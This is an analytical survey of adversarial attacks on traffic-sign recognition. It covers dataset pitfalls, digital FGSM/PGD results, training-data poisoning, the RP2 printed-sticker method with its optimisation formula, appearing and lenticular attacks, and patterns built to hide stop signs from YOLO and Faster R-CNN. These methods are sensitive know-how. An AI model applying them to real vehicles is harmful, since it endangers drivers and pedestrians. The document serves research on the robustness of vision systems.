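In GTSRB, people have already located and accurately cropped every sign, but a detector's boxes will sometimes be off-centre, too large or around something that is not a sign.

A cropped set also has a fixed list of sign types. A classifier with 43 outputs will give any other type of sign one of those 43 names, which will be wrong, unless its designers add a way to reject it. Stallkamp and colleagues originally labelled 70 types on the roads where they recorded GTSRB, but dropped every type for which they had fewer than nine usable physical signs. That removed 27 types, presumably the rarest, so the headline score includes no errors on them.

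Road signs also differ between countries. American warning signs are usually yellow diamonds, while German ones are white triangles with a red border. American speed limit signs are white rectangles with words on them, while German ones have a red ring. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015), in *Detection of US Traffic Signs*, warned that a system that works well in Europe may not work in the United States, and that research up to then had centred on European signs. Even results on the same dataset may not be comparable, because some researchers use all 47 kinds of sign in LISA, while others use a subset of 16.

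A supplementary plate below a speed limit sign may restrict the limit to lorries, wet roads or certain hours. GTSRB crops leave a margin of only about 10% around the sign, so the plate mostly falls outside the image, and none of the 43 categories covers it. A classifier can therefore get a perfect score on "speed limit 80" and still give a car the wrong limit. Electronic signs have no separate category either, though they often show bright digits on a dark background and can flicker on camera.

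Full road scenes restore some of the context that cropped images lack. LISA's labels, for example, record whether a sign is partly hidden and whether it stands on a side road. The side-road label matters because a car must ignore signs meant for other roads, but researchers discard it when they crop the image and keep only the sign's name.

### Thirty pictures of the same sign

Stallkamp and colleagues use "track" to mean all the images the camera records of one sign as the car passes it. They found between 5 and 250 images per track, discarded tracks with fewer than 30, and kept 30 evenly spaced images from each of the others. Without the 30-image limit, signs that cars pass slowly, such as stop signs, would have filled the set with near-copies. The Institut für Neuroinformatik confirms that each real sign appears in only one track, so the 12,630 test images show just 421 signs.

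All 30 images of a sign must go into the same set, either training or test. If a researcher instead shuffles the images and puts 80% into training and 20% into testing, a test image will have, on average, about 23 other pictures of the same sign in the training set, with the same scratches, lighting and tree in the background. The network could then get the answer right by recognising that particular sign, without learning anything that helps it classify other signs of the same type. The official split prevents this, but the labelled training images come in a separate archive, and researchers sometimes make their own test set from it.

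This seems to have happened in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which splits GTSRB into parts of 31,367 and 7,842 images. Together they are roughly the size of the official training set, divided 80 to 20. Neither number is close to a multiple of 30, so at least one sign must have images in both parts, and a random shuffle would put almost every sign in both. The paper reports 99.90% accuracy without an attack, which is higher than the best result on the official leaderboard. The shuffle may not explain the whole difference, but the two scores are not comparable.

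Stallkamp and colleagues had raised the same doubt about earlier sign research, including a Spanish study whose random split preserved only the proportions of each class. Preserving those proportions is sensible for other reasons, but it doesn't keep pictures of the same physical sign on one side of the split.

### Digital attacks on sign classifiers

In a digital attack, the researcher changes the pixel values of a stored image and feeds the result directly to the model. Two studies from 2025 applied the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and multi-step projected gradient descent (PGD) to sign classifiers that had no special defence.

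Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, attacked three standard image networks on half of the GTSRB test set. They repeated the experiment on ArTS, a dataset of Arabic signs in 24 categories (unrelated to the American ARTS). Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, trained a small network with three convolutional layers on all 47 kinds of sign in LISA.

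| Study | Set | Model | Attack and budget | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GTSRB | EfficientNetB0 | FGSM, 0.03 | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| Gao and colleagues | GTSRB | EfficientNetB0 | PGD, 0.03 | 98.2% | 55.5% |
| Gao and colleagues | GTSRB | EfficientNetB0 | PGD, 0.05 | 98.2% | 51.1% |
| Gao and colleagues | GTSRB | AlexNet | PGD, 0.03 | 94.3% | 46.9% |
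| Gao and colleagues | ArTS | EfficientNetB0 | PGD, 0.03 | 99.4% | 92.1% |
| Tadessa and colleagues | LISA | Small network | FGSM, 0.10 | 84.9% | 17.3% |
| Tadessa and colleagues | LISA | Small network | PGD, 0.05 | 84.9% | 12.4% |
| Tadessa and colleagues | LISA | Small network | PGD, 0.10 | 84.9% | 5.2% |

High accuracy on ordinary signs gave little protection against attack. EfficientNetB0 misread fewer than 2% of unaltered German signs, but almost half of those that PGD had altered by at most 0.03 per pixel value, a change few people would notice. On the Arabic signs, the same type of network lost only 7 percentage points of accuracy under the same attack, so the loss on one country's signs is a poor predictor of the loss on another's.

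The percentages in the table probably overstate how well the networks resist attack. An ordinary network on CIFAR-10 kept 3.5% accuracy under a 20-step attack with nearly the same budget, while Gao and colleagues' networks kept about half after ten steps. Raising the budget against their networks by two thirds lowered accuracy by only another four to six points. Sign classifiers could be much sturdier than classifiers of general photographs, but it seems more likely that the attack did not find the most damaging changes.

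The LISA experiment has a similar problem at large budgets. Tadessa and colleagues report the same accuracy, 4.21%, at budgets of 0.20 and 0.30. Their attack took ten steps of 0.02, so no pixel could move more than 0.20 from its starting point, and the extra budget went unused. Their budgets may also be on a different scale, because they normalised the pixel values before classification. If that stretched the range to run from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.05 equals only 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1, which would make the attack more impressive.

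Accuracy also doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. Gao and colleagues graded every possible confusion between two signs from 0 (harmless) to 2 (may cause a serious accident). Under PGD at 0.03, VGG16 was slightly more accurate (56.8%) than EfficientNetB0, yet it made 195 errors of the worst grade, compared with EfficientNetB0's 118. The grades are a matter of judgement, though. Gao and colleagues rate mistaking a stop sign for "go right" as harmless, but a car that turns right without stopping could hit traffic on the crossing road.

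An attacker could also tamper with the images a network learns from, a method called data poisoning. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, small changes to the training images cut accuracy on GTSRB from 99.90% to 10.6%, and a weaker version with a budget of 4/255 cut it to 52.10%. The changes make the training images too easy, so the network learns the added pattern instead of the sign. The attack stopped working when part of the training data was clean. It also requires access to a carmaker's data, unlike putting a sticker on a sign.

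### Rain and blur are not attackers

Signs can also be hard to read when no one has attacked them. CURE-TSR, a benchmark of more than two million real and simulated sign images, includes effects such as rain, snow, haze, blur, lens dirt and over-exposure at five levels of severity. Classifiers lost the most accuracy when an effect destroyed or displaced detail in the image.

Even mild processing can make networks less accurate. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) measured how several filters, meant as defences, affected accuracy on unattacked GTSRB images. A median filter, which blurs fine detail by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, lowered the accuracy of four networks by 2.6 to 5.3 points. Randomly shrinking the image and padding it back to size lowered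 accuracy by 22 points or more in two of them, but by only 3 to 4 in the other two. Images change in comparable ways whenever a car vibrates or a detector draws its box too wide.

These tests measure an average. Write $w$ for a weather effect, drawn at random from the conditions $W$ that a car meets. The accuracy in such weather is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\Pr_{w \sim W}\left[f(w(x)) = y\right].$$

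An attacker does not draw at random. Accuracy under attack counts an image as correct only if the model gets it right for every change $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\left[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \delta \in S\right].$$

If 1,000 equally likely shadows could fall on our stop sign and the classifier failed on five of them, it would read the sign correctly 99.5% of the time. An attacker who can choose the shadow could use one of those five every time, which would reduce the accuracy to zero.

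The experiments by MohajerAnsari and colleagues are close to this example. They darkened part of each sign in the image, searched for the shadow shape that best fooled GTSRB-CNN, and then tested other networks on the same images. Swin-T, a newer type of network that was not used in the search, classified 99.5% of unaltered signs correctly but only 71.1% of the shadowed ones. The unaltered GTSRB photographs already vary in lighting, and that variation caused few errors. Comparing these shadows with randomly placed ones of the same size and darkness would show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the search.

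The difference is larger over a sequence of frames. Errors from rain or vibration often change from frame to frame, so voting over several frames can correct many of them, but a pattern fixed to the sign stays there for the car's whole approach. Glare can last too, though. The washed-out priority sign fooled the winning networks in about half of its 30 pictures.

Resistance to attacks also doesn't guarantee resistance to weather. Fog can raise the pixel value of a black digit from 0.1 to 0.5, more than ten times the change that the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget allows, so a network could withstand every attack within that budget and still fail in fog.

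## Printed stickers and posters that change a sign's classification

An attacker at the roadside can print a sticker or poster and fix it to a sign, but cannot edit the camera's pixels as the digital attacks on GTSRB and LISA did. The camera then records the altered sign from wherever the car is. In 2017 Eykholt and colleagues showed that such a change could still make a sign classifier output a label the attacker chose. They cropped the images for their classifiers by hand, and later studies have tried to avoid manual cropping or make the change harder to notice.

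### What a printed change must survive

A moving car sees a sign from changing distances and angles, in varying light and weather, and perhaps through a dirty lens. A digital attack can alter the background as well as the sign, but a sticker changes only the sign, and the attacker can't rely on the background because it shifts as the car moves. Printers can't reproduce every colour, so printing introduces further errors. The change must also be large enough for the camera to register. A shift of 1/255 in a pixel value was enough to fool a network on stored photographs, but a change that small would be lost in printing or in the camera.

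Distance alone rules out most of the patterns that digital attacks produce. For an object facing the camera, the width in pixels is

$$w = \frac{F\,W}{Z},$$

where $F$ is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels, $W$ is the real width and $Z$ is the distance. The table uses a focal length of 1,200 pixels. A longer lens captures proportionally more.

| Distance | Sign 75 cm wide | Sticker 10 cm wide | Detail 3 cm wide |
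|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 18 pixels | 2.4 pixels | 0.7 pixels |
| 25 m | 36 pixels | 4.8 pixels | 1.4 pixels |
| 10 m | 90 pixels | 12 pixels | 3.6 pixels |

At 50 metres, each camera pixel averages a patch of sign about 4 cm across, so any finer pattern blurs into a single colour. The sign also appears half as wide in the image when the camera is 60 degrees to the side. A printed attack therefore needs fairly large blocks of strongly contrasting colour.

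### Computing one sticker for many views

Eykholt and colleagues called their method Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). It looks for a single printed change $\delta$ that leads the classifier to the wanted label $t$ from many positions:

$$\min_\delta \;\; \lambda\,\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS}(\delta) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, L\big(\theta,\; x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta),\; t\big).$$

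The mask $M$ is a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image. Multiplying the perturbation by it removes every change outside the chosen area, which keeps the perturbation on the sign. The attacker can also shape the mask so that the printed area has the outline of ordinary graffiti. The mask's position affected how well the attack worked, so the researchers first ran the optimisation over the whole sign to find where the classifier was most sensitive.

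The first term penalises the size of the change, measured with a distance such as $L_2$. Projected gradient descent keeps the change within a fixed limit, but here the weight $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty, so a higher $\lambda$ gives a fainter change.

NPS is the non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues took from earlier work on fooling face recognition with printed spectacle frames. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies together the distances to all the colours the printer can produce, then adds up the results:

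$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat p - p'|.$$

Here $R(\delta)$ is the set of colours used and $P$ the set of printable ones. Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A perturbation that uses 0.5 scores 0, because one factor in the product is zero. One that uses 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.024, and this penalty pushes the optimisation towards a printable grey.

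The last term is the loss for the label the attacker wants, averaged over a collection $X^V$ of views of the sign. $T_i$ moves the perturbation with the sign, so if the sign is tilted in photograph $x_i$, the sticker tilts too. Eykholt and colleagues photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, and simulated other views by cropping, brightening and distorting images. They included real photographs because they thought simulation alone would miss some physical effects.

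Averaging across views makes the sticker somewhat weaker in any single view but lets it work in most of them. It does not guarantee success in the worst view, and in the experiments the stickers failed from some positions.

### How often the stop sign became a speed limit sign

To measure success, Eykholt and colleagues photographed each sign with and without the printed change from the same distance $d$ and angle $g$. Write $c^{d,g}$ for the clean photograph and $A(c^{d,g})$ for its altered counterpart. The success rate is

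$$\frac{\sum_{c}\mathbb{1}\{f(A(c^{d,g}))=t \ \text{ and } \ f(c^{d,g})=y\}}{\sum_{c}\mathbb{1}\{f(c^{d,g})=y\}},$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The denominator counts only views in which the classifier got the clean sign right, so the attack gets no credit for the classifier's ordinary mistakes. If the clean sign is read correctly in 14 of 15 views and the altered sign gets the wanted label in 12 of those 14, the rate is 12/14, or 86%.

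The stationary tests used 15 combinations of angle and distance, with distances from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). For the drive-by tests, the researchers filmed the sign with a phone from a car that started about 250 feet (76 metres) away and drove towards it at up to 20 mph, then classified every tenth frame.

| Printed change | Network | Wanted label | Stationary views | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
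| Poster of a whole stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Poster of a right-turn sign, arrow altered | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | Not reported |

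The graffiti-like stickers failed in five of the 15 views, four of them from only 5 feet away. In the ten views where they worked, the label "speed limit 45" never scored above 0.70. If a recognition system ignored labels that scored below 0.5, the stickers would have produced "speed limit 45" in only eight views. The system would still have missed the stop sign, because "stop" never scored above 0.40 in any view. In the other seven views, it would have given no label at all.

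Voting over several frames would not have helped either, because the art stickers made LISA-CNN misclassify the sign in 84.8% of frames. If the errors in each frame were independent, a majority vote over five frames would give the wrong label about 97% of the time.

### How much help the attack had

These rates are high for paper stuck on a sign, but Eykholt and colleagues had white-box access to both networks, which made the attack easier. They left open whether such attacks would work without that access. They argued that an attacker could approximate a car's model by reverse engineering it, but Wang and colleagues later judged that nobody could yet do this effectively for production systems.

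Neither network was especially accurate. LISA-CNN misread 9% of unaltered signs, even though it only had to distinguish the 17 most common kinds, and GTSRB-CNN was much less accurate than the winner of the 2011 German contest. The researchers had no German stop signs to experiment on, so they replaced the ones in GTSRB-CNN's training and test images with American ones. The success formula excludes views in which the network misread the clean sign, but a more accurate network might still have been harder to fool.

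The track was straight, and the car's top speed was 20 mph, as in slow city traffic. At that speed, the approach takes about 8.5 seconds. If the phone recorded 30 frames per second, taking one frame in ten would give about 25 images per run, and more at lower speeds. The drive-by percentages are probably based on only dozens of images of a single altered sign.

Hand-cropping probably helped the attack most. The researchers cropped every image so that the altered sign lined up with the clean images used in the optimisation. They then repeated the art sticker test with random crops that contained at least most of the sign. Against LISA-CNN, the stickers produced the target label 70% of the time and some wrong label 90% of the time. Against GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%. Eykholt and colleagues note that any wrong label is a safety risk, since the car still misses the stop sign. But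 they give no accuracy for clean signs under the same random crops, so bad crops may account for some of the errors.

### Letting software find the sign

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) replaced hand-cropping with software that looked for circles in each video frame, cropped any it found and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels for a classifier trained on GTSRB. The software discarded labels with low scores.

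The researchers started from existing traffic signs, company logos and blank round signs. The attacks on logos and blank signs are appearing attacks. These attacks exploit the classifier's fixed list of labels, which has no entry for a logo. Unaltered logos got low confidence scores and labels that changed with the viewing angle, so the software could usually ignore them. Altered logos got the same label with high confidence under most simulated conditions.

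The optimisation resembles RP2 but uses only simulated views. Because very small changes can disappear in printing and filming, it also sets a minimum on the size penalty, so that shrinking an already small change brings no benefit.

Sitawarin and colleagues first tested hundreds of altered images on a computer. Of the altered traffic signs, 54% got the intended label, and 37% of them still did under simulated changes of angle, brightness and size. They then picked two strong examples of each kind, printed them 30 inches (76 cm) wide and mounted them on a pole. A car with a camera behind the windscreen approached from about 25 metres at 16 km/h, and the software processed every fifth frame. For the transfer attack, they ran a second network on the same videos.

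| Starting point | Digital transfer attack | Drive-by, white-box | Drive-by, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign | 7.1% | 92.8% | 96.7% |
| Logo | 14.3% | 52.5% | 32.7% |
| Blank sign | 3.3% | 96.5% | 97.7% |

The near-perfect transfer in the last column probably overstates how well printed attacks carry over to unknown networks. That column gives only the better of two signs, while the white-box column averages both. The digital tests, which used whole batches of images, suggest that most attacks did not transfer. Both networks had also learned from the same training images, which may have helped the attacks transfer. An attacker who can test many designs on the real target may find one that works, but the odds are much worse without such testing.

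The drive-by rates are also not comparable with those for RP2, because Sitawarin and colleagues counted only the frames in which the software had found a sign. At 16 km/h, each approach gave the software about 34 frames. If it found the sign in 20 of those and gave 19 the label the attacker wanted, the rate would be 95%, although the attack had worked in only 56% of the frames. They also chose speed limit signs as both the original and the target, and suggest that this similarity may have made the attack easier.

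In digital tests, adversarial training with single-step attacks cut the success rate of altered traffic signs from 54% to 2.5% and that of logos from 86% to 11%. The drop was proportionally smaller for logos, probably because the network had trained only on attacked traffic signs.

DARTS also describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the model. A lenticular print, like a postcard whose picture changes as it tilts, can show the driver one sign and the camera another. In an indoor test from 1.9 metres, the classifier correctly named the sign visible from each angle. Strictly speaking, these prints are not adversarial examples, because a person looking from the camera's position would agree with the classifier.

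With the lenses that Sitawarin and colleagues used, the driver's and the camera's lines of sight to the sign have to differ by at least 12.5 degrees. A windscreen camera might be 30 cm higher or lower than the driver's eyes, in which case the angle reaches 12.5 degrees only when the sign is within about 1.4 metres. The trick therefore looks impractical against an ordinary car on a road, though it could work better when the camera is mounted far from the driver's eyes.

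### One sticker for several signs, and stickers at the edge

RP2 computes a new perturbation for each sign. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for plain black or white rectangles that would cause an error when placed in the same position on any sign. Their search needed only the labels and scores that the network returned for each trial image, not white-box access.

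The paper's evidence comes from three Street View images, of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign, with stickers added digitally rather than printed. LISA-CNN was the only network tested. It was shown six combinations of one or two stickers on each sign and misclassified 16 of the 18 resulting images. The two it classified correctly both showed the yield sign. The percentages in the paper, from 24% to 95%, are the network's confidence in its wrong answers, not the attack's success rate.

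"Universal" overstates this result, because Etim and Szefer searched for the best sticker position on the same three images that they report. We do not know whether the stickers would work on other images. The stickers could also be large, up to half the sign's width and height. For a single black sticker, confidence in the wrong label mostly rose with the sticker's size, which suggests that much of the effect came from covering the sign. In 15 of the 16 errors, the network chose the label "pedestrian crossing", which may be its usual output when something blocks part of a sign. Randomly placed stickers of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

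Ji and colleagues instead changed only a narrow band along the edge of the sign, since drivers look at the number or symbol in the centre. Their attack is untargeted, so the optimisation lowers the correct label's score, averaged over random rotations, sizes and lighting. It also penalises colours and textures that stand out from the sign.

The researchers attacked four classifiers trained on 58 categories of Chinese signs, with accuracies from 96.8% to 99.4%. In digital white-box tests, the highest success rate over 100 rounds of training ranged from 80% to 92% across the classifiers. For the physical test, they printed the adversarial examples that had transferred best between classifiers, photographed them with a phone and cropped the photographs. The prints fooled the classifier used to generate them 78.3% of the time and the other three between 43.3% and 51.7% of the time. All four had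 correctly classified prints of the unaltered images.

Those transfer rates are higher than the digital ones in DARTS, although causing any error is easier than causing a chosen one. The physical test was also easy, because Ji and colleagues used A4 paper at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres and angles of no more than 15 degrees. A printed sign that fills the width of the page looks as large at 1.5 metres as a 75 cm sign does at about 5 metres. Success fell with distance even within 1.5 metres, which the researchers attribute partly to the small prints.

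The band was 4% as wide as the image, or roughly 3 cm on a full-size sign. With the example camera, it would span less than one pixel at 50 metres and fewer than four at 10 metres. An edge patch could still work close up, but by then a car would probably have classified the sign correctly in many frames.

### Whether people notice

A person may read an altered stop sign correctly and still notice that something is wrong with it. Whether people read the sign correctly matters for the definition of an adversarial example, while whether they notice the alteration affects how long the sign stays up before someone reports it. Researchers have often addressed both questions with argument or formulas.

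Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti so that they would "hide in the human psyche". This is plausible, since many real signs have graffiti that drivers ignore, but the researchers did not test it on anyone. Their posters were subtler but covered the whole sign, so putting one up would be more conspicuous than applying a few stickers.

Sitawarin and colleagues measured visibility with the $L_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. They acknowledged that this distance might not match what people see and called for user studies. They didn't use a visibility measure for blank signs, because the attack could fill the permitted shapes with any colour.

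Ji and colleagues used four formulas to compare original and altered images. One of them, structural similarity, gives 1 for identical images. Their edge patches averaged 0.929, while an earlier patch attack scored higher, at 0.959, but was less successful at fooling the classifier. Scores are high partly because most of the image is untouched, so even a small, garish patch can score well. The optimisation penalises the average colour difference between the patch and its surroundings only above 12 on a standard scale, but according to the guide that Ji and colleagues cite, differences of 10 to 49 are clearly noticeable.

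*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-to-image (T2I) generator to make posters that look like street art or logos but that detectors identify as traffic signs. This is called an appearing attack, and it doesn't alter any existing sign. Across several angles, distances up to 30 metres, and sunny, cloudy and night-time conditions, detectors identified the false sign in 83.3% of frames. They detected the false stop sign least often at night, in 47.8% of frames.

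Ma and colleagues showed 121 people images produced by their own method and by earlier methods. They asked whether each image contained a real sign of the given type, and whether it was likely to appear in daily life.

| Image | Saw a real sign | Likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sign | 90% | Not reported |
| Earlier image generator, with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| Earlier image generator, without the word | 26% | 18% |
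| Earlier pixel-based pattern | 21% | 12% |
| Ma and colleagues' method | 21% | 41% |

Most participants mistook the most natural-looking fakes for real stop signs. Ma and colleagues do not count these as successful attacks of this kind, because they fool the driver as well as the car. Among the patterns that people did not mistake for signs, the team's own images looked the most ordinary, but 59% of participants still did not think them likely in daily life. Participants were also answering direct questions about pictures, whereas a driver passes a poster in a few seconds while watching the road. The study therefore provides a rough ranking of methods but cannot be used to estimate what share of drivers would notice.

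In another test, Ma and colleagues generated stop signs with one feature removed and showed them to 100 people. Only 19% recognised the image as a stop sign when the word "STOP" was missing, compared with 28% when the colour was missing and 35% when the shape was. The detector, by contrast, reported a stop sign in 82% of the images without the word but in only 62% of those without the right shape.

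There were only three images of each kind, but the result suggests why attackers can fool software without fooling people. People rely heavily on the word, while the detector relies more on the outline and colour. A change confined to the rim of a stop sign, like Ji and colleagues' patches, leaves the word intact for the driver, although the driver may notice that the rim looks odd.

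## Attacking detectors that must first find the sign

The stickers of 2017 fooled classifiers that received hand-cropped images, but a car also needs a detector to find the sign in the full camera image. Researchers disagreed that year about whether a printed pattern could fool a detector too. By the end of 2018 several teams had shown that it could, but their patterns were large and visible, and usually worked less well on detectors the attacker had not studied.

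### How a detector decides that a sign is there

YOLO v2, a detector used in much of this research, lays a grid of 19 by 19 cells over the picture and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. Each box has a position, a size, a confidence that it contains an object, and a probability for each of 80 labels. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how the software narrows these down. It scores each box by multiplying its confidence by the probability of its most likely label, and discards boxes that score below a threshold. Where the remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score.

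Suppose three overlapping boxes on our stop sign score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.25. The detector reports the first box and discards the other two as duplicates. If a sticker lowers the first score to 0.1, the second box takes its place and the detector still reports a stop sign. A hiding attack has to push all three below the threshold at once. Eykholt and colleagues did this by minimising the highest stop sign score anywhere in the picture,

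$$J(x) = \max_{s,\,b} \; P(s, b, \text{stop sign}),$$

where $s$ runs over the grid cells and $b$ over the boxes in each cell.

An appearing attack needs only one box to score highly. In their version, the optimisation first raises a box's confidence above 0.2, then raises the probability that its label is "stop sign". Once that probability passes 0.5, the product of the two exceeds 0.1, their detection threshold, and the detector reports a sign.

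As the car approaches, the sign grows and moves across the grid, so a printed pattern has to work in many cells and at many sizes. Some detectors search at several scales to handle the change in size. YOLO v3 uses three, and it only has to find the sign at one of them.

Detectors also use the sign's surroundings, which a sticker cannot change. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) filmed a stop sign carrying a patch meant to hide it from the detector. They filmed from 25 metres down to 1 metre, indoors and outdoors, with and without the sign's pole. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

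| Detector | Indoors, no pole | Indoors, pole | Outdoors, no pole | Outdoors, pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 100% | 92.4% | 76.6% | 53% |
| Faster R-CNN | 91.1% | 75.1% | 81% | 67% |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they digitally pasted the sign into indoor and outdoor pictures, so lighting could explain only part of the gap between the laboratory and the street. The detector was trained on signs on poles beside roads, which makes a sign in that setting harder to hide.

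YOLO is a one-stage detector, meaning that a single network predicts boxes and labels together. Faster R-CNN has two stages: one network proposes regions that may contain an object, and a second part classifies each region. One-stage detectors are usually faster and two-stage detectors more accurate. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, point out that several proposed regions of different shapes can cover the same sign, and the attacker has to mislead the classification in all of them. They averaged the loss over all $m$ regions $r_i$,

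$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(F(x'_{r_i}),\, t\big),$$

where $F(x'_{r_i})$ is the classifier's output for region $r_i$ of the altered picture and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The detector discards surplus regions in a step that gradients cannot pass through. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage, treated the surviving regions as fixed, improved the pattern slightly, and repeated.

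### The dispute of 2017

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera would defeat printed attacks. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs with three attack methods, printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The small prints stood in for a full-size sign a few metres away. The table shows how often YOLO detected the printed signs.

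| Print | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Same method in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Search for a small change (L-BFGS) | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, two of the attacks roughly halved detection. At 1.5 metres none of them made a difference, but YOLO missed 72% of even the unaltered prints at that distance. The fast gradient sign attack did reduce detection at 1.5 metres when it was computed on a sign classifier instead, which produced a coarser pattern. YOLO detected only 7% of those prints, compared with 30% of the matching unaltered ones.

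Lu and colleagues also fixed printed, altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it, recording two frames per second. YOLO rarely missed the altered signs. In one run it classified the sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in the rest. They concluded that a car could simply take a majority vote over the frames.

These attacks were weak by later standards. The researchers computed each pattern from a single photograph without adapting it to other distances, and they acknowledged that much of their attack on YOLO targeted outputs unrelated to stop signs. Their results are good evidence against the attack methods of the time. They asked whether someone could build a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

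RP2, the method behind the 2017 stickers, seemed to provide one, since it averages over many views of the sign. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 team's photographs and videos in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no counts for the videos because Lu, Sibai and colleagues thought the effect too obvious to need a statistical test.

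Their explanation was that close cropping had made RP2's attack easier, because the pattern always arrived at nearly the same size and position. A detector's boxes are much less exact. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is the area it shares with the true box divided by the area the two cover together, and a score of 0.5 often counts as correct. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of the sign's width scores exactly 0.5. The pattern then reaches the classifying part of the network well off-centre or partly outside the box.

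That is plausible, but the test had a simpler limitation. The RP2 team had computed its stickers on two small sign classifiers, so testing them on YOLO and Faster R-CNN was a transfer attack on very different networks. The result showed that stickers that fool a sign classifier do not necessarily fool a detector, but it could not show whether a pattern computed against a detector would fool it. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced such a pattern that worked.

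Two months later, three of the same four researchers produced one themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They optimised a pattern against Faster R-CNN using frames from 12 videos filmed while approaching stop signs. They then printed three versions at full size, the third with an extreme pattern, and drove past them.

| Version | Altered sign detected | Unaltered sign detected |
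|---|---|---|
| First | 65% of frames | 58% of frames |
| Second | 43% | 48% |
| Third, extreme pattern | 37% | 74% |

The detector missed only the third clearly more often than the unaltered sign. The comparison put the attack at a slight disadvantage, because the unaltered signs were 20 inches wide and the altered ones 30, and smaller signs are harder to detect. Stickers covering only a small part of the sign worked only occasionally. Lu and colleagues now accepted that physical attacks on detectors exist, but thought that the search for boxes was a natural defence, since every pattern that worked needed very large changes.

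### Attacks designed for detectors

The RP2 team had released a short note claiming that its new stickers fooled YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Chen and colleagues objected that the note gave no method and came with only a short-range indoor video. Their own attack, ShapeShifter, appeared in April 2018 with its code. It altered only the red part of a stop sign and left the word "STOP" white so people could still read it.

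They mounted each altered sign in a car park next to an ordinary stop sign and drove towards the pair from about 60 metres away at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the ordinary sign in every frame.

| Wanted label | Frames | Reported as a stop sign | Reported as something else | Nothing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any wrong answer | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

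This is the most convincing of the early tests because the ordinary sign rules out distance, light and a poor detector as explanations. The attack hid the stop sign much more often than it produced the chosen label, which appeared in less than half of the frames. However, the test consisted of only one slow drive per sign in good conditions, with white-box access to a general-purpose detector. Chen and colleagues doubted that a real car would use such a detector and thought that people would probably notice something wrong with the signs. Fainter versions did much worse indoors. The fainter "person" sign escaped detection as a stop sign from only 13% of positions, compared with 93% for the stronger version.

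The full account of the YOLO attack followed in July. Eykholt and colleagues had found that RP2's patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the size of the change, which gave smoother patterns that still worked at longer range. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

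| Printed change | Place | YOLO v2, white-box | Faster R-CNN, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster over the whole sign | Outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | Indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Two stickers | Outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

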